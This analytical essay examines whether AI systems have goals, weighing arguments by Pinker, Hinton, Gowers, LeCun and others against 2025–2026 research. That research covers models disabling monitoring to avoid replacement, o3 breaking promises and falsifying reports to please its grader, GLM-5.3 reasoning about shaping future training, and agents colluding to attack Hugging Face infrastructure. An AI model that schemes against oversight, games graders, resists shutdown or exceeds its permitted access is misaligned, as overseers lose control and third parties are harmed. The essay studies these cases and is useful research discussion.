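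*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes and answers four arguments, the first of which is about intelligence. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point this progress will take AI past human level. They disagree here only about how capable AI can become, so Alexander could win the exchange without showing that a more intelligent GPT would have goals.

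*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), his longer essay for Quillette that November, opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with others at the AI Futures Project. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills nearly all of them in mid-2030. Pinker takes the scenario as a forecast and judges it by its dates. He points out that 2027, which the authors had called their modal year, was about six weeks away, and concedes that their median dates were later. He does not switch readings here, because the scenario itself gives expected dates and he objects to it on that basis.

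### From "today's AI systems" to "no reason to fear"

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, begins with today's systems and ends with the future. It opens by disputing a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In Harari's version, GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, hired a human through the website TaskRabbit, and tricked the worker by claiming to have poor eyesight. The transcripts show that researchers had instructed the model to hire a human and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. OpenAI's published summary of the test left out the instructions, so readers could easily think the model had come up with the goal itself.

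The essay then goes through these steps:

| Step | Reading |
|---|---|
| "Today's AI systems show no evidence" of having developed their own goals, desires or will to survive. | Descriptive |
| To care about its survival, an AI would need a body that has to keep itself going. | None; a claim about what any such system would require, at any date |
| Today's language models and agents have nothing like that. | Descriptive |
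| A machine that did have it would sometimes refuse to work, which would make it less useful. | None; a possible reason for companies not to build one |
| There is "no reason to fear AIs developing a will to live". | Forecast |

Between the first step and the next, the writer asks whether the stories should scare us "not as truths but as warnings". The writer recognises the gap between the descriptive and forecast readings and tries to connect them with a claim about bodies. That claim comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who thinks that only a system that has to maintain itself can care about anything. Whether or not the claim is right, most essays of this kind offer no premise linking the two readings.

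The argument doesn't establish its last step. If caring requires such a body and today's systems have none, then today's systems don't care about surviving. Whether future systems could care depends on whether anyone builds a machine with such a body, which Di Paolo calls "not inconceivable". The fourth step suggests why companies might not, since few customers would pay for software that replies "Not today". But the essay uses this point to mock the companies' publicity, not to make a prediction. The most charitable reading adds the premise that nobody will build such machines because they would make bad products. The argument would then be valid as an argument about felt desire. A critic could answer that people sometimes build things out of curiosity rather than for profit.

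Up to this point the essay's only fault is an unstated premise, but it equivocates on "self-preservation" in its reply to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. Hinton had told the writer that an intelligent agent will derive the goal of surviving from whatever other goals it has. The essay replies, "Self-preservation can't be a subgoal; it has to be the core goal." In Di Paolo's theory, self-preservation means that a system cares about its own existence. In Hinton's argument, it means that a system avoids being switched off because its job isn't finished. Once these meanings are separated, the two claims don't conflict. A system without a living body may be unable to care whether it exists, and it may still block attempts to switch it off halfway through a task.

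The writer makes one exception to the reassurance, "Unless, of course, we tell them to," but it isn't clear how much this covers. In the test behind Hinton's best-known example, researchers told a model to promote renewable energy at all costs, and the model acted to avoid being replaced. If that counts as telling an AI to avoid shutdown, then the exception covers any agent with an ambitious assignment, which includes much of what worries people like Hinton. If only a direct order to survive or take over counts, the writer hasn't addressed the example.

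Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom the writer also interviews, compares chatbots with the video generator Sora. Nobody worries that Sora will try to avoid shutdown to finish a clip, and Mitchell thinks people worry about chatbots only because chatbots use language. This may explain some of the fear, but Sora stops once it has made its clip, so the comparison fits a chat assistant better than an agent. Mitchell also warns that giving these systems access to people's bank accounts could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

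### From one test to "they want to survive"

Hinton told the renewable-energy story in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. In his version, researchers told a chatbot they were going to replace it, then found that it had copied itself to another server. He said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down", and added, "This has already happened." According to Quanta Magazine, he concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do".

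"This has already happened" is a descriptive claim about a past event, and the test did take place, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Hinton's. One model, told to pursue a goal at any cost, took a step that would keep it running. That is some evidence of steering, and the instructions explain what the model was steering towards. People mostly want to survive whether or not anyone has given them a job, and they have feelings about it. To get from the test to "like we do", Hinton has to change the meaning of "want" from steering for the sake of an assigned goal to something much closer to felt desire, and he has to move from "this thing" to "they". He justifies neither change, so the lecture equivocates. A sceptic who argues from a lack of feeling to a lack of steering equivocates in the opposite direction.

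The argument could easily avoid changing its claim midway by saying only that, in 2024 or 2025, a demanding goal and some information about its replacement were enough to make a model act to avoid being replaced, even if nobody had told it to value its survival. That claim would still interest anyone who plans to give an agent a demanding goal.

When the Quanta writer asked whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a survival instinct, Hinton gave a different argument. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive "in order to achieve the goals we gave it". Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving, he said, "it will derive this goal".

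The question was about an existing system, but Hinton's answer is about any agent that meets a description. It has the same form as the design reading, except that the specification includes goals instead of excluding them. The answer applies to Claude only if Claude is intelligent enough and forms subgoals in the relevant way. To make it a forecast, we must add the claim that people will build agents like this and give them goals that a shutdown would stop them achieving. Hinton doesn't state these premises, but they are much easier to defend than "they want to survive like we do", since companies already sell agents that divide a task into subtasks. He also doesn't need the word "instinct", because an agent can work out that it must keep running to finish a job without having a survival instinct.

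Mitchell objects that people don't work like this. Someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. Hinton could accept that and still hold that the person will avoid being run over on the way. The two are partly talking about different strengths of goal. Grace treats utility maximisation as a strong and well-defined sense of goal-directedness. With many utility functions, a maximiser would have a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, potentially including all the resources in the universe. A maximiser that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube would each want control of the same resources, even though it might seem that they could agree on red cubes.

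Fetching coffee is a goal in a much weaker sense than a maximiser's. An argument uses "goal" in two senses if it establishes its first premise for maximisers and then applies the result to assistants with errands. Hinton avoids this as long as he concludes only that agents will try to stay switched on until they finish. If he concludes that they will seize control, he needs the stronger sense of "goal" or a separate reason why an errand would lead them to do so.

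The argument could also become impossible to test. If an agent lets its operators switch it off in the middle of a task, a believer can reply that it wasn't "sufficiently intelligent". In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticises the theory behind Hinton's argument more broadly, arguing that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world. Arepo suspects that no better definition would fix this. Hinton could at least make his own argument testable by naming a level of ability, and a kind of task, at which he would expect an agent to resist being switched off.

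By September 2026, Hinton was distinguishing more carefully between present and future AI. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that "at present" the main concern of AI systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". About the future, he says only that an AI "may derive subgoals" that make it want to get rid of people. He adds that a more intelligent AI might be safer if its main concern were human well-being.

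Hinton illustrates this with an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would understand that the person wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live better. In this example the danger doesn't simply grow with intelligence. But an AI can understand what its user meant without being motivated by it, which is why Hinton puts so much weight on the AI's main concern. He doesn't equivocate here, and he states the premise that his shorter statements leave out.

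### Treating AI as though it wants things

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to avoid the question of whether AI really wants anything. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog review, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they concede in the third chapter that AI has no wants or desires of its own, and argue that people can still reason about it as though it did. In later chapters, he writes, they "go all in" and treat superintelligent AI as having preferences and acting in its own interest.

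If this summary is right, the book moves from attributing goals to an AI to forecasting what a superintelligence will do. This need not be equivocation, because the forecast can work without the AI having anything the third chapter denied it. "As though" can stay in every sentence. The superintelligence would behave as though it preferred a world without humans, and people would die as a result even if it had no such preference.

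The argument does need the premise that treating advanced AI as though it had preferences will keep giving correct predictions in situations nobody has tried. This can fail. The owner of the house-tidying robot made of if-then rules can predict its behavior this way only until something happens that the rules don't cover. The same method should keep working in new situations if a system searches for ways to reach an outcome. So the premise amounts to saying that advanced AI will steer toward outcomes, and that claim needs its own evidence.

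Fortnow thinks of any computation as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical device that follows instructions, reads and writes memory, and produces an output. Such a machine, he says, "does not have wants or desires". He grants that simple instructions can produce behaviour that nobody understands, and cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can determine from any program's code whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. But he argues that our failure to understand a program is no evidence that it has desires. If AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

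Fortnow's claim about Turing machines applies to future computers as well as current ones. If a reader also keeps to one sense throughout, either felt desire or agency that doesn't come from training, then computers have none and won't develop hostile agency of that kind. Fortnow concludes that he worries less about hostile AI than about people who misuse AI or trust it too much. That conclusion requires the premise that goal-oriented behaviour is less dangerous when it comes from training, which he doesn't state or defend. A chess program like AlphaZero also gets its skill from training, and it still beats its opponents.

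Fortnow's readers noticed some of this in the comments. One asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, then computation can produce agents that at least strongly appear to have goals. Another cited Dennett's intentional stance and used Rice's theorem against Fortnow. This reader argued that if nobody can work out in general what a program will do from its code, people need another way to predict complicated programs, and supposing that the programs have goals may be the best one available. Fortnow is still right that this doesn't prove the programs feel anything. He ends by accusing the book of replacing mechanism with metaphor, but its authors didn't offer the metaphor as an account of the mechanism.

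Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human words to predict what an AI will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the AI as human in every respect. The strong kind can exaggerate what a system has in common with people, as in Hinton's "like we do". It can also lead someone to assume that an AI won't go to great lengths to cheat on a pointless test because no human would, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

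### Gowers on his own earlier argument

Timothy Gowers once argued much as the sceptics do, and has since described how his view changed. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which has never been published. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument was roughly that AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us all, and he doubted that it had any.

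The first half is true in any sense of "want", as long as the sense stays the same, because nothing can want to kill people without wanting something. If the second half is a doubt about the AI of January 2025, it needs a further claim about later AI to answer someone who fears the AI of 2035. If it is a doubt about whether machines can want anything at all, it doesn't need that claim, but it has to rest on something about machines that no later design could change. As Gowers now tells it, the argument doesn't equivocate in either form, but it depends mostly on a premise that he didn't state.

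Gowers now calls this a "layer-1" argument. In his scheme, the first layer of a debate contains the arguments that occur to people when they first think about an issue, the second contains the usual replies, the third contains the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when a climate denier repeats a layer-1 argument whose answer takes two seconds to find, and he came to think he had been doing the same with AI. He says he had deliberately avoided the subject for a while because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities he might discover, much as he had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people told him nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

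He gives up his old argument partly because he now defines "wants" by behaviour that seems to serve an aim, with or without any feeling behind it, and partly because of evidence from the Hugging Face attack, which he hadn't read about in detail when he began his first draft. In a passage that Cheung quotes, he writes that such incidents show "beyond all reasonable doubt" that AI can want things in roughly the way people had feared.

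The definition and the evidence don't support quite the same claim. A chess program from the 1990s already behaves as though it were fulfilling aims, so under the definition alone AI had wants long before 2025 and Gowers didn't need the incident. The incident matters for the stronger claim about wants of the worrying kind. This affects his estimate of the risk, which Cheung sets out as a product of three probabilities:

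$$P(\text{doom})=P(A\mid K,W)\;P(K\mid W)\;P(W)$$

Here $W$ stands for AI having any wants, $K$ for its wanting to kill us, and $A$ for its having the means to do so. The formula works only if $W$ means the same thing in every factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI is certain to have wants in the weak sense, and that an AI with weak wants has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to kill us. Suppose also that AI has a 50 per cent chance of having wants in the strong sense, meaning lasting objectives, and that the chance it wants to kill us is 20 per cent if it has them and zero if it doesn't. Either way, the probability that AI wants to kill us is 10 per cent. But if someone combines the 100 per cent from the weak sense with the 20 per cent from the strong one, the answer doubles only because the meaning changed. Gowers puts $P(W)$ at basically 100 per cent and states which sense he means,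 so he doesn't equivocate there, but anyone who reuses his figure has to keep his definition too.

His evidence can also refute "AI has no goals" as a report, since one clear incident is enough for that. The same incident doesn't show what share of future systems will have goals or what those goals will be.

Gowers writes that he is far too uncertain about the size of the risk to persuade anyone of a particular position. He advises people who dismiss the danger with a bottom-layer argument to find out the usual answers to it and respond to those. A sceptic who follows this advice might accept that agents have wants in Gowers's sense but deny, as Mitchell does, that an agent given an errand has any reason to seize power.

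## Do today's systems lack goals?

Read as a report, "AI has no goals" means that no AI system in use in December 2026 has goals. If steering towards an outcome counts as having a goal, this has been false for decades, because chess programs do that. But people who say it today usually mean language models, so the question is whether any language model in use has goals. One clear case would settle this, but several of the most striking results of 2026 don't count, because they come from research models or from half-trained versions that no customer had.

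AI products have moved a long way towards agency. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, and trains its newest models to start helper agents and divide a job among them. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes new training methods for long tasks, which its developers designed to improve "autonomous decision-making". These descriptions show what developers are trying to build, but it takes experiments to find out whether the models steer towards goals.

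### Finding a way across a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model read a text map of a square grid and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The researchers generated 300 grids, 7 to 15 squares wide, ranging from open floors to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each.

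On open floors, every move was one of the best available, compared with about two-thirds in the tightest mazes. The perfect score on open floors is weak evidence of a goal because the task is easy, which is also why the formal measure of goal-directedness gives low scores for reaching easy targets. The model did about as well when the researchers mirrored or rotated a grid, or swapped the start with the goal. This is better evidence, because it means the model was heading for the goal wherever it was, and not just tending to move down and to the right.

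In another version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. Fetching the key is an instrumental subgoal, though an easy one, since the prompt explained what keys and doors were for. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two times in three. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A system that steered perfectly towards the goal would have had no reason to prefer that route.

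They also trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got only about 70 per cent of squares right, but on average they put the goal within two squares of its true position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent would have been right on the reconstructed one. These errors therefore look like the result of heading for the right place with an inaccurate internal map. The researchers couldn't establish that this map causes the moves, because altering the activity in a single layer of the network didn't change what the model did.

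The model also seemed to have a weak plan for its next few moves. The researchers used its activity before it began to reason to predict its next five moves, and they got all five exactly right about 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing.

This is enough to show that a publicly available language model can steer toward a goal. But its means were very limited, as it had only four possible moves, and it had nothing to gain from stopping anyone else. The goal came from the prompt and lasted for one run.

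### When the prompt supplies the goal

A sceptic can accept all this and say that the model was only following instructions. This objection matters more when the behaviour is alarming. The best-known case is the experiment behind Hinton's remark that a chatbot didn't want to be shut down. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave models a goal and told them to achieve it at all costs. The models then came across information suggesting that their developers wanted something else, and had a chance to get round the developers by doing something unethical, such as disabling a monitoring system. Some models sometimes did so.

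In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) argue that much of the research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, fails to rule out the more mundane explanation that AI models tend to follow instructions where they can. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Researchers who tell a language model that nothing matters except its goal may likewise be prompting the behavior they observe.

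One way to check would be to keep the conflict and change the story. Suppose a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert, and the model then learns that another is better. Summerfield and colleagues consider wavering between the two formally equivalent to many findings about scheming, though nobody would cite it as a threat to humanity. They also object to anecdotes and loose definitions. One study of models that played chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as a form of hacking, although some may just have been bad moves. They do accept its finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games. In another study, a model blackmailed an employee in a scenario that had closed off the other ways of reaching its goal.

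Later evidence from Apollo Research supports them on how much the prompt matters. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) significantly influence how deceptively GPT-5 behaves.

The objection defeats the claim that the shutdown experiment uncovered a wish to survive. It is much weaker against the claim that the model had a goal, because an assigned goal still counts as a goal in the risk argument. The researchers told the model what to achieve and left it to decide whether to disable the monitoring. Summerfield and colleagues accept that agents already form subgoals that nobody gave them, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem.

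That reply has limits because the scenario made the unethical option easy to find, so the experiment is poor evidence that a model would find such an option unaided. It also doesn't show what the same model would pursue under a different prompt. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, whose performance doesn't predict what he will do after the show. If a goal disappears when someone deletes a paragraph of instructions, the system was steering toward that goal but had no lasting objective.

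### A goal that nobody wrote down

A better test would leave the goal out of the prompt and include a proper comparison. One such goal might come from reinforcement learning, which companies use to train their models. A model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the outside which of these the model has learned.

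*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believed about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader gives higher marks for double quotation marks in computer code, while users prefer single ones, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how a program runs. Both copies then wrote code for tasks that didn't mention anyone's preferences. If each copy used the style it believed would get higher marks, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

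The subjects were four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the pull towards the grader's preference grew during training. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law, the results changed comparatively little between versions. So the later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more impressionable.

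The researchers then ran a test with higher stakes than the one on quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then got a coding task it could finish only with that tool. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

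| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the measure that the researchers used for coding style:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates of promise-breaking. A gap of 0.7 means the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise, and a gap of 4.2 means it multiplied them by nearly 70. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

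This provides much of what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. The two copies differed only in their invented documents, and the prompt contained no instruction to please a grader. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please one party or another. It identified the right party in most cases, although on three of four tests it showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

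The scope of the finding is less clear. On two of the four main coding tests, the evidence for a rise during training was mixed. The versions of o3 weren't products, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking separately for each kind of task, because a model might reason about graders when it writes code and ignore them when it chats. The disposition they found carried over from quotation marks to promises and reports, which is more than a single prompt could explain, but their results don't show that a model pursues one objective everywhere.

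A lasting objective would also have to extend beyond the current task, and there is some evidence of this in a released model. In transcripts of routine tests at Apollo, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) noticed that GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5, occasionally reasoned that developers might use its answers as training material. In deciding how to act, it took into account that a bad action now could then make similar actions more likely in later models. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to provoke the behaviour.

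The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting seemed to be ones it thought its developers shared. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking. The evidence about GLM-5.3 is the sort that Summerfield and colleagues warn about, because it comes from reading transcripts rather than from an experiment that compared conditions. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect what produces its behaviour. When OpenAI examined models near the end of capability training, it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training. Still, nobody had prompted GLM-5.3 to think about its successors, so the complaint about "at all costs" prompts doesn't apply.

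### What the attack on Hugging Face shows

The incident of July 2026 took place on a larger scale than any laboratory test, though it wasn't an experiment and had no control group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had been told to solve each task through one specified weakness in the target software, and that any other method would fail. If anything, then, the prompt discouraged them from trying to succeed at all costs.

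The agents behaved much as the definition of steering requires. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with one another. When the agents could not solve a task by permitted means, they looked for other ways. They were more likely to join in the longer OpenAI let them work.

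METR also had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The system classified 97 as wanting to learn about the program that would score them, and only 25 as acting on a direct assignment or division of labour. It classified 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared computing infrastructure. That is a small, real case of the convergent subgoals in the risk argument. METR warns that the investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail.

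The agents don't seem to have acted out of hostility. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but very few of them held back for that reason.

The incident is poor evidence for a survival instinct. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, or end their runs early, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One with a large remaining budget concluded that the sacrifice was rational. An agent that wanted above all to keep running wouldn't have agreed. These cases also complicate the idea that each agent cared only about its own score, because some gave it up to help the group. METR says they may have done this because developers had trained them to collaborate in certain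 settings, but it didn't investigate this.

The attack also doesn't show that the agents had lasting objectives. One passed its notes to another that had the same task and more time, so a project could continue after the agent that started it had stopped. But the episode lasted only days, and activity against Hugging Face dropped after many runs ended on 12 July. The behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that Codex customers get, and attempts to break into infrastructure could fall to less than 1 per cent of their previous rate. That is reassuring about the product, and it also suggests that the agents weren't pursuing a fixed aim that they would pursue in any setting.

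About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public, though OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards for the test. No customer was using the system that attacked Hugging Face, but a released model took part, so this behaviour is not limited to unreleased models.

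### A verdict for each sense

| Sense of "goal" | Is it true that no language model in use has goals? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Felt desire | Unknown | December 2026 |
| Attributed goal | No | July 2026 at the latest |
| Steering | No | February 2026 at the latest |
| Lasting objective | Not refuted, but in doubt | December 2026 |

None of these studies measures feeling. The Hugging Face transcripts contain emotional language, and one agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others, but a network trained on human writing could produce those words whether or not it felt anything. Someone who says today's AI has no felt desires may be right, and these experiments give them no reason to change their mind.

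The evidence is much clearer on attributed goals. An observer who assumed that the agents in July wanted to pass their test could have predicted much of what they did, including their attention to the scoring program. The same assumption would have helped little in predicting the behavior of a 2022 chatbot that answered one question and stopped.

The conclusion about steering rests on GPT-OSS-20B, a model people can download and use, and the events of July showed steering by far more varied means. This doesn't imply that every product steers, or that any does so reliably. A defender of "no goals" could still call all of this following instructions, but that wouldn't help anyone predict which rules an agent will break along the way.

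The remaining verdict could change soonest. Late versions of o3 followed the grader across several kinds of task, and GLM-5.3 sometimes looks beyond the task it is doing. But nobody has shown that a language model in use keeps an objective of its own across contexts and acts on it against resistance. A customer can also give an agent an instruction with no end date, and these studies don't establish how faithfully it would pursue one over months. "No language model in use has a lasting objective of its own" is therefore a defensible report in December 2026, if the speaker includes the date and checks again when the next models come out.

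## What would carry the claim from today's systems to future ones

Suppose no language model in use in December 2026 has a lasting objective of its own. That tells us about the models of 2035 only if we add a premise linking the two, and people who argue from "no goals" usually rely on one of four. The simplest is that future AI will be like past AI. The other three each give a cause for the lack of goals: AI did not evolve, AI is not alive, or AI learns only to predict text. If that cause still holds in 2035, AI should still lack goals. Some people also predict that developers will choose not to build agents, but commercial pressure pushes developers to build them.

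### AI has had no goals so far

1. No AI system so far has had a lasting objective of its own.
2. Future AI systems will resemble past ones in this respect.
3. Therefore, no future AI system will have one.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues partly in this way. He writes that "none of the AI systems we've built so far" have the drives of evolved creatures, and that if nobody asks them anything, they will sit there until the end of time. He then quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects a superintelligent AI to also wait for input, "just as it was designed to do". That description fits a chatbot better than an agent, which developers design to keep working without further input.

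Line 2 is reasonable when the same process produces the old cases and the new ones. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the value of a perfect record in that ideal situation. If all $n$ cases so far had some property, the probability that the next $m$ cases all have it is

$$P=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

The rule assumes that every underlying rate was equally likely to begin with, and that old and new cases come from the same source. If 100 AI systems have all lacked lasting objectives, the probability that the next one also lacks them is 101/102, or 99 per cent. But the forecast is about every later system, and the probability that the next 100 all lack them is 101/201, or about 50 per cent.

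The record is even less useful if developers change how they build AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, made several claims about the limits of language models that illustrate this. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) listed planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good at. One of his reasons was that if each word or fragment has a probability $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ fragments is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1 per cent, an answer of 500 fragments would be correct less than 1 per cent of the time.

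By October 2026, LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software development. At a press event in Seoul, he said that in other fields current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error, but an agent that runs its code and reads the error message often can.

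LeCun had written that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign", and he could fairly say that developers have since made one. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best, and says these are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). His claim about pure LLMs may therefore still be right, but anyone who used it in 2024 to predict what AI companies would sell two years later would have been wrong.

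One of Boudry's readers drew the opposite forecast from much the same history. The reader commented that AI was just a chatbot about a year ago, but that agents now pursue goals for perhaps an hour, and that this time horizon doubles about every seven months. If that continued, agents would reach a 40-hour week in about three years and a 2,000-hour working year in about six and a half. This is also induction, but it projects the trend instead of the latest state. It has weaknesses too, because the doubling may end, and an agent that can finish a year's work would not necessarily resist someone who tells it to stop.

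A defender of the claim could assume only that systems will be alike as long as developers use the same methods. That assumption reasonably supports predictions about a product's next release or two. Predicting further ahead requires knowing why AI has lacked goals and whether that reason will last.

### AI did not evolve

1. Only natural selection produces a drive to survive or dominate.
2. AI systems do not come from natural selection, and future ones won't either.
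3. Therefore, no future AI system will have such a drive.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in 2019, in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They think people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation that, like horns, can help an animal survive without making it want to dominate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely solitary lives and the females don't seek dominance. They argue that AI never needed to evolve a survival instinct, so its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

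That last remark presupposes that AI will have goals. Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only a forecast about two particular drives, not the conclusion that advanced AI will have no goals.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, disputes line 2 in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI development arguably meets all three, since companies produce many different models, some survive in the market and others don't, and new models inherit features from successful ones. Natural selection tends to favour selfishness, so Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to produce deceptive, power-seeking AIs.

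*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs counts as selfish, whatever its aims. Selection could therefore make AI selfish in this sense without giving it any goals.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but answer that dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, some breed more than others, and puppies take after their parents, yet most breeds are friendly because breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection comes in degrees and tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind. They consider AI development far from blind because engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, borrow improvements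 from rival models, and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry's shorter essay (2025), also titled *The Selfish Machine*, adds that GPT-4 did not spawn GPT-5 after competing with other models in the wild.

The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could evolve a drive for dominance and resist being switched off if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. So line 2 has to include a forecast that people will keep control of how AI reproduces. Boudry finds it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose, though he doubts this would end the world.

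Two biologists and an AI researcher, Viktor Müller, Eörs Szathmáry and Luc Steels, argue that the comparison with dogs gives false reassurance. Their main objection, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that breeders selected animals for things like fur and milk, which didn't affect how easily people could control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity and so close the gap that makes control possible. Boudry replies that people have been making chess computers stronger for decades without making them any harder to control. He says a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be "programmed directly" or come from thousands of generations of blind selection.

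But there is a third way for a machine to start protecting something. AlphaZero learned to protect its king by playing against itself. Nobody programmed it to value the king's safety, and natural selection played no part. It protects the king because losing the king loses the game. This doesn't alarm anyone, because the program can only make chess moves, and none of them affects its power supply. Chess programs are easy to control because they can do so little, and that would be true even if they had evolved. A coding agent, by contrast, may have access to the computer it runs on and to messages from the people who might stop it.

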